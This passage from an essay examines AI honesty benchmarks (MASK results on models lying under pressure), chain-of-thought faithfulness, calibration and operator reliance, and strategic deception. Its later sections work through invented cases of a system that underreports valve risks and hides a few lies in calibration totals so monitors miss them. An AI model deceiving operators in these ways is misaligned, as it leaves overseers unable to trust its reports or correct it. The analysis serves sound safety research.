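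True statements can also mislead. If the engineer asks whether the change is safe, the system might reply that the change passed all forty automated tests, without adding that none of them involves the alarm. The reply is truthful and honest as defined above. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid such replies. They include this in a wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", along with clarity and good calibration, but they think the ideal is too vague to enforce. They suggest instead that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. A truthful system would have to say yes or decline to answer, but the method works only if the engineer thinks to ask.

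Omission is an even harder case, because neither definition requires a system to say anything. If the engineer asks only about the valve controls and the system doesn't mention the alarm, it has asserted nothing false and nothing it disbelieves.

Finally, a system might have no view about the alarm and produce whatever sentence tends to get changes approved. Hicks and colleagues (2024) call this indifference to truth "bullshit". It fails the honesty condition, since the system asserts something it doesn't believe, but it isn't a lie in the ordinary sense, which requires the speaker to think the statement false. Evans and colleagues define lying more broadly for AI systems, to cover this case. Their definition is a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, regardless of what the speaker believes. They didn't count GPT-3's falsehoods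 as lies, because by default nothing selected them for an effect on the reader.

### Estimating what a model believes

To test honesty, an evaluator needs some account of what a model believes. Evans and colleagues suggest that the beliefs ascribed to a system should predict how it behaves where it is competent, and correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. The second requirement is a reason to read beliefs from a model's internal states, which a later section covers. Most current tests use only the first requirement and look at behaviour alone.

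*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. An evaluator can then catch the model contradicting its belief under pressure. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues wanted to separate honesty from accuracy because, they argued, developers had been presenting tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model could appear more honest simply by knowing more.

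The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are private to help detect whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", for which the researchers know the correct value.

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which people wrote to make a false statement tempting. It may cast the model as a public relations assistant with awkward facts to hide, ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or ask it for disinformation.
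2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, the evaluators record that the model has no belief.
3. A second language model reads each response and works out which value of the proposition it commits to, if any. Vague statements such as "some people say" don't count as a commitment.
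4. A program compares the value stated under pressure with the value given in the neutral setting. If they differ, the response is a lie. If they match, it is honest, even when both are wrong.

The researchers also compare the neutral answer with the correct value and call the match *accuracy*. Accuracy in this sense is what Evans and colleagues mean by "undeluded". It differs from truthfulness, which concerns what the system states.

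Two checks suggest that the procedure works reasonably well. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its admissions matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and most lied readily. The table lists five of the models. The third column, calculated from the two before it, covers responses in which the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

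| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same accuracy, but one lied more than twice as often as the other. Even the best results were worse when the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples, and GPT-4o on 63.0%.

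The benchmark's headline honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so evasion and confusion count as honesty. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores best in the table because it usually had no belief to contradict or avoided the question. When it had a belief and took a clear position, it contradicted the belief nearly half the time. An operator comparing systems should look at the honest and lying percentages separately.

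Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1), while honesty fell (−0.60). But small models lie less partly because they have fewer consistent beliefs. When the researchers left out examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the ten-run measure it disappeared. The evidence therefore supports the claim that scale alone doesn't make models more honest, but not the stronger claim that it makes them less honest.

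Another finding has some bearing on whether honesty belongs with a system's goals. The researchers asked each model to choose between honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, and used its choices to estimate how strongly it preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference lied less on the benchmark. This is only a correlation between two kinds of behaviour, and a model's choices in a questionnaire may not reveal much about what it pursues elsewhere. Still, the correlation is what one would expect if lying under pressure depends on what a model values as well as on what it knows.

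### Later scores and the problem of role-play

Models released after the paper did much better. On the 500 private examples, Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, gives Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score of 95% when it reasons before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% with reasoning and 72% without. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% and a later version 53%, so reasoning alone doesn't ensure a high score. Scale AI, which helped to build the benchmark, reports that evasion and missing beliefs account for roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a high score doesn't mean that a model nearly always stated what it believed. The prompt writers also worked adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which may have made the test harder for those models.

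Developers now report MASK results alongside calibration. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a lie rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. On a set of very hard exam questions, the root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.58 to 0.19. xAI used different questions and methods for the two measurements, and neither result could have been inferred from the other. xAI suggests that the lie rate may have fallen because the model follows instructions better, which isn't quite the same as having a stronger goal of being honest.

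A few months later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reported far lower rates, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. But the company had changed the grading so that a response no longer counted as a lie when the model was obviously and knowingly playing a role. The published figures don't show how much of the drop came from the new models and how much from the new rule.

The dispute behind the rule is real, because an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying, and many pressure prompts give the model a part to play. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one doesn't believe with the intent that the receiver accept it, but their benchmark never checks for intent. They tried to build intent into the examples by choosing realistic situations, such as press statements and grant proposals, in which the output could deceive someone. That seems right from the reader's side,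 because a false press statement misleads the public whether or not its author was in character. But it is weaker evidence about the model, because a model that writes a false statement for a client who asked for one may still answer its own operator honestly.

MASK also leaves out some of the harder cases described earlier, such as lies of omission. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers explained that these count as evasion, although they too can manipulate what a user believes.

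### Whether models have beliefs to contradict

If models have no beliefs, the benchmark measures something other than honesty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that language models may have rich internal representations, but doubt whether these guide behaviour in the way beliefs must. They also ask how models whose outputs change so easily could have the stable beliefs that the theory seems to require. A model whose answer to a plain question changes with the wording might have no settled view to misrepresent.

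*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a different worry, that a model might have no representations that aim at truth, as beliefs do. A belief is defective if it isn't true. A model might instead represent "breaking a mirror brings bad luck" as something people commonly write, which would be accurate even though the sentence is false, and all of its representations might be of this kind. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to such difficulties by proposing testable conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like.

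Ren and colleagues count an answer as a lie only when the model's neutral answers were consistent, which excludes unstable models. They also found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so the objection from instability is strongest for the smallest models. For the others, something in the model reliably produces one answer in neutral conditions and a different answer under pressure. An operator has reason to care about that difference whether or not philosophers call it lying.

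A more serious limit is that a model can pass any consistency test by repeating the same falsehood. MASK would then record a mistaken belief and an honest statement, even if the model internally relied on the true answer. It would also miss a model that recognised the neutral questions as part of a test.

About a quarter of the private examples don't use neutral questioning. Their prompts give the model the relevant facts and then encourage it to tell a user something else. The evaluators therefore know what information the model had, but they still have to assume that it accepted those facts.

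### Explanations and the process behind them

An explanation is faithful when it matches the process that produced the output. Suppose the system tells the engineer, "I rejected this change because it removes a backup sensor." The change does remove a backup sensor, and the system represents it as doing so. But the system would have approved the change if a senior colleague hadn't written "looks risky" in the comments. The explanation is accurate about the plant but unfaithful, because it gives the wrong reason for the rejection.

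One could treat faithfulness as truthfulness about a single subject, the system's own workings. An unfaithful explanation can then be honest, since a system may be mistaken about why it answered as it did, as people often are. Faithfulness still needs separate tests, because evaluators can't look up the causes of a model's answers in a reference work. They have to change something and see what happens to the output.

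Recent work focuses on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In one common test, the evaluator asks a question with and without a hint toward a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Other tests corrupt a step in the reasoning, or make the model unlearn that step, to check whether the final answer depended on it.

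*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects several results from such tests. Young (2026) evaluated 12 openly available models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. In an experiment that corrupted reasoning steps, the steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Other researchers found that some models, especially those trained to imitate the outputs of larger ones, retrieve an answer from memory and then write plausible reasoning to justify it.

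Training that rewards only correct answers seems to make a model's explanations even less faithful. In a 2026 experiment described in the same paper, reinforcement learning of this kind lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. The score depends on the final answer, so nothing discourages the model from writing reasons that had no part in producing it. A similar mechanism rewards confident guessing.

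These percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on how faithfulness is measured. A classifier, usually another language model, has to decide whether a passage of reasoning acknowledges a hint or merely mentions it, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to the choice of classifier. The results also depend on which text the evaluator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how models' reasoning diverges from their answers, and an operator who sees only the answer may miss an influence acknowledged in the reasoning.

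### What the engineer needs to know

To decide whether to install a change, the engineer needs true answers, and calibrated confidence where the system can't be sure. If the alarm is off, a sincere assurance that it works is no better for the plant than an insincere one. Where she can check answers against the software or later events, she can judge the system without a theory of what it believes.

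A system's honesty matters more when a user can't check its answers, and when she must decide what to do about an error. If the system believed its wrong answer, she can give it better documentation or stop using it for that kind of question. If it didn't believe the answer, she has to find out what in its training or instructions favoured the false answer, and until then she has less reason to trust its assurances about anything else. Honesty also makes it worth asking the system whether it has left anything out.

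She needs a faithful explanation when she wants to apply a judgement to a new case. If the system rejected the last change because of the backup sensor, she can expect it to catch the same fault in a different part of the plant. But if it rejected the change because of a colleague's comment, it may approve the next dangerous change that has no comment beside it.

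## The case for treating honest outputs as monitoring tools

Hendrycks and colleagues explained why operators need calibrated and honest outputs, but they never argued for the classification itself. The following argument fits what they wrote:

1. Operators have to decide when to trust a system and when to override it.
2. They decide well only if the system's outputs track what it knows.
3. Developers can improve this tracking without changing what the system pursues.
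4. Work that improves what operators can see, and leaves the system's aims alone, is monitoring.

Therefore, work on calibrated and honest outputs is monitoring.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises allow. If developers can improve tracking without changing a system's aims, then some work on honest outputs is monitoring. But in other cases, outputs may become honest only once the system's aims change. Classifying the whole topic as monitoring requires assuming that such cases are rare or unimportant.

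### Whether operators have a real choice

An override helps only if the operator has something better to fall back on, so Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the human participants got 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for when to override would have raised accuracy to no more than about 78%.

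People judge a model's answers better when they can check them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), participants answered difficult medical questions after reading a model's response, and they could follow its links or search the web. Those who saw no confidence information accepted more than 80% of the right answers and only about half of the wrong ones. The engineer at the chemical plant is closer to this position. She can inspect the software, and she can also hold a change back until she knows more, an option that experiments of this kind usually leave out. Premise 1 is safe for operators like her, but it is much weaker for people who must answer at once on a subject where the system is more accurate than they are.

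### How people read a system's confidence

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers, most with explanations, and estimated the probability that each was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

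People who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.50 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence. The models had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates were higher when the wording was more confident. They then kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. On these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulated a system whose wording always matches its confidence. No participant used such a system, but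 the result is what we would expect if premise 2 is true.

The confidence figures don't need to be calibrated from the start if people can learn to correct them. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in an animation. The colours were in fact equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI counted as right half the time, and participants learned the outcome after each of 50 trials.

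| AI's confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who started with overconfident scores eventually did as well as those with standard ones. They had mentally relabelled the scores, much as Foster and Hart's method relabels forecasts. Reversed scores were harder, and 44% of the people who received them never learned to use them properly. These participants needed scores that differed between right and wrong answers in a way they could learn. But they also got feedback within seconds. The engineer may not find out for months that a change was unsafe, so she has more reason to want figures she can take at face value.

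In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. An operator who reads "90%" may therefore be learning how ready the model is to commit to its answer, which is useful but isn't what premise 2 requires.

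### Better confidence without better decisions

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the participants in their multiple-choice experiments to answer the questions themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make the participants' answers more accurate, even though it helped them recognise which of the model's answers were doubtful. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

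Xu and colleagues tried to solve this by calibrating the model's and the participants' confidence, then using those figures to choose whichever answer was more likely to be right for each question. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952. The method failed mainly because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, which calibration doesn't fix.

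The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, which is when an operator ought to override it, seeing its answers made no significant difference.

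People can decide badly even when an AI's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game with 703 participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. The player then saw an AI's probability of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design for three groups, which differed only in which cards the players saw.

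In one of these groups, the game showed too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, and too many when it was less red. The players' own evidence therefore seemed to confirm the AI's figure in just those piles where it was off. When these players began with the worse guess, they were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end with the better one than players in the other two groups. Adjusting the AI's figures to take account of the players' own confidence recovered only about two points. The experiment followed a theoretical result in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), which proves that in some situations a rational person can never make the best decisions from calibrated confidence. ("Alignment" in both titles means a fit between the AI's confidence and the person's, and has nothing to do with a system's goals.)

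An operator's own confidence also affects whether they follow an AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds that someone would adopt a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the AI's. This can reduce overconfidence in someone who is more overconfident than the AI, but it makes an overconfident person more so when the AI is even more confident.

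*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which showing an AI's confidence improved diagnoses. In the paper's own question-answering experiments, however, confidence did little to predict whether people switched answers.

Premise 2 is too strong. People decide fairly well in some settings without confidence information, and good information often fails to help them. A weaker, more plausible premise is that outputs that track what a system knows help operators who have another source of information and know how to combine the two. This is enough for the argument, since the same is true of most instruments.

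### Changing the report and leaving the system alone

Premise 3 is easiest to defend for systems that have no goals in any rich sense. Suppose a weather model gives a 90% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on 75% of them. The forecasting office can publish 75% whenever the model produces 90%. This leaves the model's equations unchanged, and it would be odd to say that the office had changed the model's goals.

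An image classifier works the same way. Its developers can rescale its confidence after training without changing the label it picks for any scan. Xu and colleagues rescaled GPT-5-mini's confidence using isotonic regression. They fitted a curve from the model's stated confidence to its actual accuracy on 634 questions with known answers. The only constraint was that higher stated confidence could never map to a lower figure. They then applied the curve to the model's stated confidence on new questions, leaving the model itself unchanged.

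Rescaling can't help the operator tell which of two equally confident answers is wrong, though. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the operator would be left with fewer than 38 right ones and about two wrong ones.

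Separating right from wrong answers more reliably requires either a second model that monitors the first or a change to the system's training. Adding a monitor clearly leaves the system's aims unchanged, but training might change them. Damani and colleagues rewarded their model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers, and its accuracy hardly changed. A defender of premise 3 can say that the model was still trying to answer the same questions and had only become better at reporting how likely its answers were to be right. A critic can reply that a model rewarded for accurate reports may come to pursue them, which would be a change in its aims. For a small model answering trivia, this dispute is mostly about words. It matters more for a system with aims of its own, because accurate reporting may conflict with those aims.

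### Honest reports of bad aims, and kind lies

Honesty and good aims seem to be different properties, since each can occur without the other. If they were the same property, developers could not improve one without the other, and premise 3 would fail.

Suppose the chemical plant's scheduling system pursues output and gives no weight to wear on the valves. When the engineer asks why it wants to postpone maintenance, it answers that postponing raises this month's output and that it ignores damage to the valves. When she asks how likely a valve is to fail, it says 30%, and valves given that estimate fail 30% of the time. The system is honest and well calibrated, but its aims are bad for the plant. Its honesty doesn't make the schedule safer, but the engineer can learn from its answers what is wrong with the schedule.

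A system with good aims could also mislead people for their own benefit. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) came close to testing this. Participants did simple tasks, such as identifying the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. They gave an answer, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. People often ignored the advice, although it was usually better than their own first answer. So the researchers modelled how people use advice and searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the most accurate final answers. The search favoured overstating the confidence without changing the recommendation.

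In a group of British participants, the inflated figures raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with the original, roughly calibrated ones. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, so it had no aims. But the experiment shows that a system that aims to help people be right can have reason to tell them something false. A system trained only to improve its users' decisions might learn to do so.

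Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. The benefit also might not last. Their participants never learned which pieces of advice had been wrong, whereas Li and Steyvers found that people who received feedback learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 trials. If a system exaggerates its confidence to help users, they may learn to discount its high scores even when those scores are accurate.

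Honest reporting may well be some evidence of good aims, even though the scheduling system shows that it isn't proof. Ren and colleagues found that models which more strongly preferred honest outcomes also lied less under pressure.

### Whether better readings make a system safer

Premise 4 is mostly a matter of definition, but one could object that reading a system better doesn't remove any hazard. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer's review of a course Hendrycks created, objects that monitoring identifies hazards after deployment and doesn't stop anyone from deploying a dangerous model. If the scheduling system is going to wear out the valves, a clear statement of its plans won't protect them.

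The usual reply is that detection lets someone intervene. The same review notes that a wet-floor alarm can get someone to mop the floor as well as make people walk around it. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, adds in a comment on the review that an anomaly detector could recognise situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a reading prevents harm only if someone has the time, authority and inclination to act on it. Some displays may even make people less careful. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed participants a diagram with a confidence level for each step of the model's reasoning, the estimated chance that someone clicked a link to check an answer fell from 56% to 32%. None of the three displays they tried improved accuracy. The experiment shows that people can treat a report of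 uncertainty as a substitute for checking. It doesn't show what well-calibrated figures would do, because the researchers hadn't selected the confidence levels for quality and many may have been too high.

The oil and gas engineer also doubts that calibration is safety work at all, since a model that forecasts better is a more powerful model. This criticism doesn't apply to rescaling, which gives the operator better information without changing the system's answers. Training a system to recognise its own mistakes is harder to defend in this way, because the same skill would help it work without supervision.

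### What the classification makes clearer

If honest outputs are monitoring tools, a model's confidence figures are there to help an operator, and a test of them that involves no operators is incomplete. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) makes a similar point, that measuring calibration is often not enough to understand the risk of people relying on a model too much. A developer who thinks of honesty purely as a trait of the model might stop testing once its statements match its internal estimates. On the monitoring view, the developer would also have to check whether long explanations make readers too confident.

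Treating honest outputs as monitoring tools also lets people measure progress without agreeing about values. Two managers may disagree about how much risk a plant should accept for an extra day's production. They can still agree that changes the system rated 90% likely to be safe were safe only 80% of the time, and both will want that gap to shrink. They would have to settle whether the system has the right aims by other means, and perhaps couldn't.

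Classifying calibration as a monitoring tool also works for ordinary machine learning. A hospital's image classifier can be dangerously overconfident, and a doctor needs to know when to ignore it, but there is little to say about its goals. If calibration were classified as part of alignment, researchers would have to leave such systems out or describe them as if they had goals.

Finally, treating honesty as separate from alignment discourages people from assuming that an honest system has good intentions. A good score on an honesty test gives the engineer a reason to ask the scheduling system about its plans and give weight to its answers, but not a reason to let it run the plant unsupervised.

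These benefits depend on premise 3. The clearest examples supporting it are systems like the weather model, which has no stake in how people use its forecasts. Strategic deception threatens the premise. When an operator's false belief would serve a system's goals, those goals help determine what the system reports, and developers may no longer be able to correct the reports without changing the goals.

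## Strategic deception and the case for treating honesty as a matter of goals

Unlike a weather model, which would make the same errors if nobody read its forecasts, a strategically deceptive system produces misleading outputs in order to influence what the reader believes.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a user can't tell from a false statement alone what caused it. A language model assures someone that good clinical trials support taking a certain supplement for anxiety. The assurance is false, and there are three possible causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce something that resembles its training text. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with a user who seems to believe in the supplement, because training on human approval rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping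 the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user thinks well of the supplement.

Ignorance and learned agreement produce behavioural deception, in which the misleading output is a by-product of training. The engagement case is strategic deception, for which Shi and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The system pursues an objective.
2. It represents misleading the recipient as a way of advancing that objective.
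3. It selects the misleading output on that basis.

Each condition requires only functional evidence, so nobody has to settle first whether a model has intentions like a person's. The remedy for a false statement depends on its cause. An ignorant model needs better information, an agreeable one needs raters to reward different behavior, and one that pursues engagement needs a different objective.

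The difference is one of degree. Most sycophancy today, meaning telling people what they seem to want to hear, is probably behavioural. But a model that could predict how raters respond could choose to agree with them for that reason, and its answers would look the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that "strategic" describes the best explanation of an output and can't be determined from the output alone.

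*AI Deception* lists three signs that a falsehood is more than an accident. It becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what recipients do. An invented reference that happens to impress one user doesn't show all three signs. But the falsehoods of a model that had only learned to agree with people probably would, so the signs are better evidence of a useful habit than of Shi and colleagues' second condition.

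Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that 58% test behavioural deception. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, and 18% test whether it leaves out something relevant. Only three touch on statements that are true but misleadingly framed, and none of those makes framing its main subject. Users are the target of deception in 76% of the benchmarks, evaluators in 16%, and developers or the training process in 6%. A strategically deceptive system might well prefer misleading truths, since fact-checking doesn't catch them, and might have most to gain from misleading its evaluators, but few of the benchmarks test for either.

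### Bluffing and intention

Philosophers usually reserve "deception" for intentional acts, and some AI researchers have tried to define intention without looking inside a system. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. Under this definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

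Belief and intention are both patterns of behaviour here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is what makes its policy worth choosing, so that it would be content with some other policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

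Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its average score, calculated from these payoffs, depends on its policy and on how the target responds:

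| Signaller's policy | Target attacks only after a retreat | Target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A weak signaller does slightly better by bluffing than by being honest if retreating would lead the target to attack, and slightly worse if the target would never attack. When it defends, it is therefore bluffing to prevent an attack, which meets the definition of deception. The target is still right to trust the signal, because nine in ten defenders are strong.

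A signaller that always defends behaves the same whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. Oddly, it still counts as deceptive, because the definition requires only that a deceiver not believe what the target believes. Under a stricter definition, which required the deceiver to believe the opposite, it would not count as deceptive.

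In the supplement example, this definition excludes the ignorant model and includes the one that pursues engagement. The agreeable model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, so it would go on agreeing even if the user's approval were guaranteed. But if developers retrained it with approval guaranteed, it would gain nothing by agreeing and might stop. Sahbane and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects, so the classification depends on whether retraining counts as adapting. Shi and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they count the agreeable model's claim as behavioural deception.

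### When the report and the hazard share a cause

The war game illustrates most of the argument for treating honesty as a matter of goals. Reporting is an action, and a system that pursues an objective chooses its actions by their expected consequences. When an operator's false belief would serve the objective, the system has a reason to misreport. Almost any objective can create such a reason, even if the system has no malice or desire to lie.

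A system has the strongest reason to deceive its operator when she would act against its objective if she knew the truth. Suppose the chemical plant's scheduling system, which pursues output and ignores wear on the valves, can predict that the engineer will halt production if she learns that a valve has a 30% chance of failing. An honest version of the system would tell her. A version that chooses its reports, like its schedules, to increase output will give a lower figure. It will do this for the worn valves, whose condition she most needs to know about, and report accurately on the sound ones.

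Engineers rely on gauges partly because a gauge and a boiler tend to fail for unrelated reasons. If one schedule in a hundred is dangerous and a gauge independently misreads one time in a hundred, a dangerous schedule gets past the gauge in one of every 10,000 schedules. If the objective that makes the schedule dangerous also leads the system to misreport it, the rate is one in a hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that their areas of research would act as layers of protection with different weaknesses. A system's own reports can't be such a layer when the system chooses them to serve the same objective as everything else it does.

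The premise that developers can improve a system's reports without changing its aims fails here. They would have to give the scheduling system an aim that outweighs the gain from misreporting, such as pursuing output only in ways that don't mislead people, or stop relying on its reports.

### A forecaster that gains from belief

Two illustrations with invented numbers show how such a system's confidence figures would behave. The Brier score makes an honest report the best one for a forecaster that cares only about the score. Suppose a forecaster with real probability p also gains g × r from being believed when it reports r. Its expected payoff is

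g × r − (r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Raising the report adds to the payoff at a rate of g and subtracts from it at a rate of 2(r − p). The two balance at

r = p + g/2,

and the forecaster reports 1 if this comes to more than 1. With p = 0.6 and g = 0.2, it says 0.7. Its payoff is then −0.11, compared with −0.12 for the honest report.

An operator could correct this exaggeration if g is always 0.2. She will see from the record that answers given at 70% are right 60% of the time, and she can subtract ten percentage points. She loses some information at the top, because the forecaster says 100% whenever p is 0.9 or more. But if g varies and she doesn't know it, a report of 70% could come from a forecaster with p = 0.7 and g = 0, or from one with p = 0.4 and g = 0.6.

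Developers can also reduce exaggeration by giving the score more weight. Multiplying the Brier loss by ten cuts the exaggeration from ten percentage points to one. Checking fewer reports has the opposite effect. If developers can find out what happened in only one case in ten, the expected loss falls to a tenth, and the same forecaster does best by claiming 100%. A scoring rule therefore protects least against exaggeration on questions that are hard to check.

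Operators usually act on a threshold, which concentrates the distortion in the reports that change their decisions. Suppose the engineer installs every software change that the system rates at 90% or more, and the system gains 0.04 each time she installs one. If the real probability is p, the system loses (0.9 − p)² by reporting 90%, which is less than 0.04 whenever p is above 0.7. So the system reports 90% for every change with a real probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and reports the others honestly.

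These examples concern calibration as much as honesty. If goals can corrupt a system's statements, they can corrupt its probabilities in the same way.

### Twenty lies in ten thousand answers

The forecaster above exaggerates often enough to be detected, but a system that lies rarely may not be. In the second illustration, a system gives 10,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 9,000 are right. If it turned 20 of the right answers into lies, its accuracy would fall to 89.8%. With a sample of this size, chance alone moves the figure by about 0.3 points (one standard error), so nobody would notice the drop.

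The system can remove even this small discrepancy. If it gives another 200 answers that it is sure of and also says 90% for those, it has 9,180 right out of 10,200, which is exactly 90%. It needs ten such answers to offset each lie. The group's Brier score is 0.09 both before the lies and after the added answers, so switching to that measure doesn't help. The system would have earned a better score by saying 100% for the answers it was sure of, but the engineer can't make that comparison without knowing which answers those were.

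If she rechecks 500 of the 10,200 answers by hand, she will find on average about 50 wrong ones, including one lie that may look no different from the honest mistakes.

This kind of record-keeping requires a system to know which answers it can safely understate and to expect that someone will look at the totals. The illustration shows only that a calibration test would not detect this behavior, not that any present system does it.

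### Deception in the 2021 paper

Hendrycks and colleagues recognised in 2021 that systems might deceive people to serve an objective, but they spread the subject over several parts of their paper. They don't discuss motive in the part on honest outputs, but raise it shortly afterwards under emergent hazardous capabilities, which is also in the monitoring section. There they warn that advanced agents may learn to deceive "not out of malice" but because it helps them win human approval, and that agents that plan well could hide the deception from monitors.

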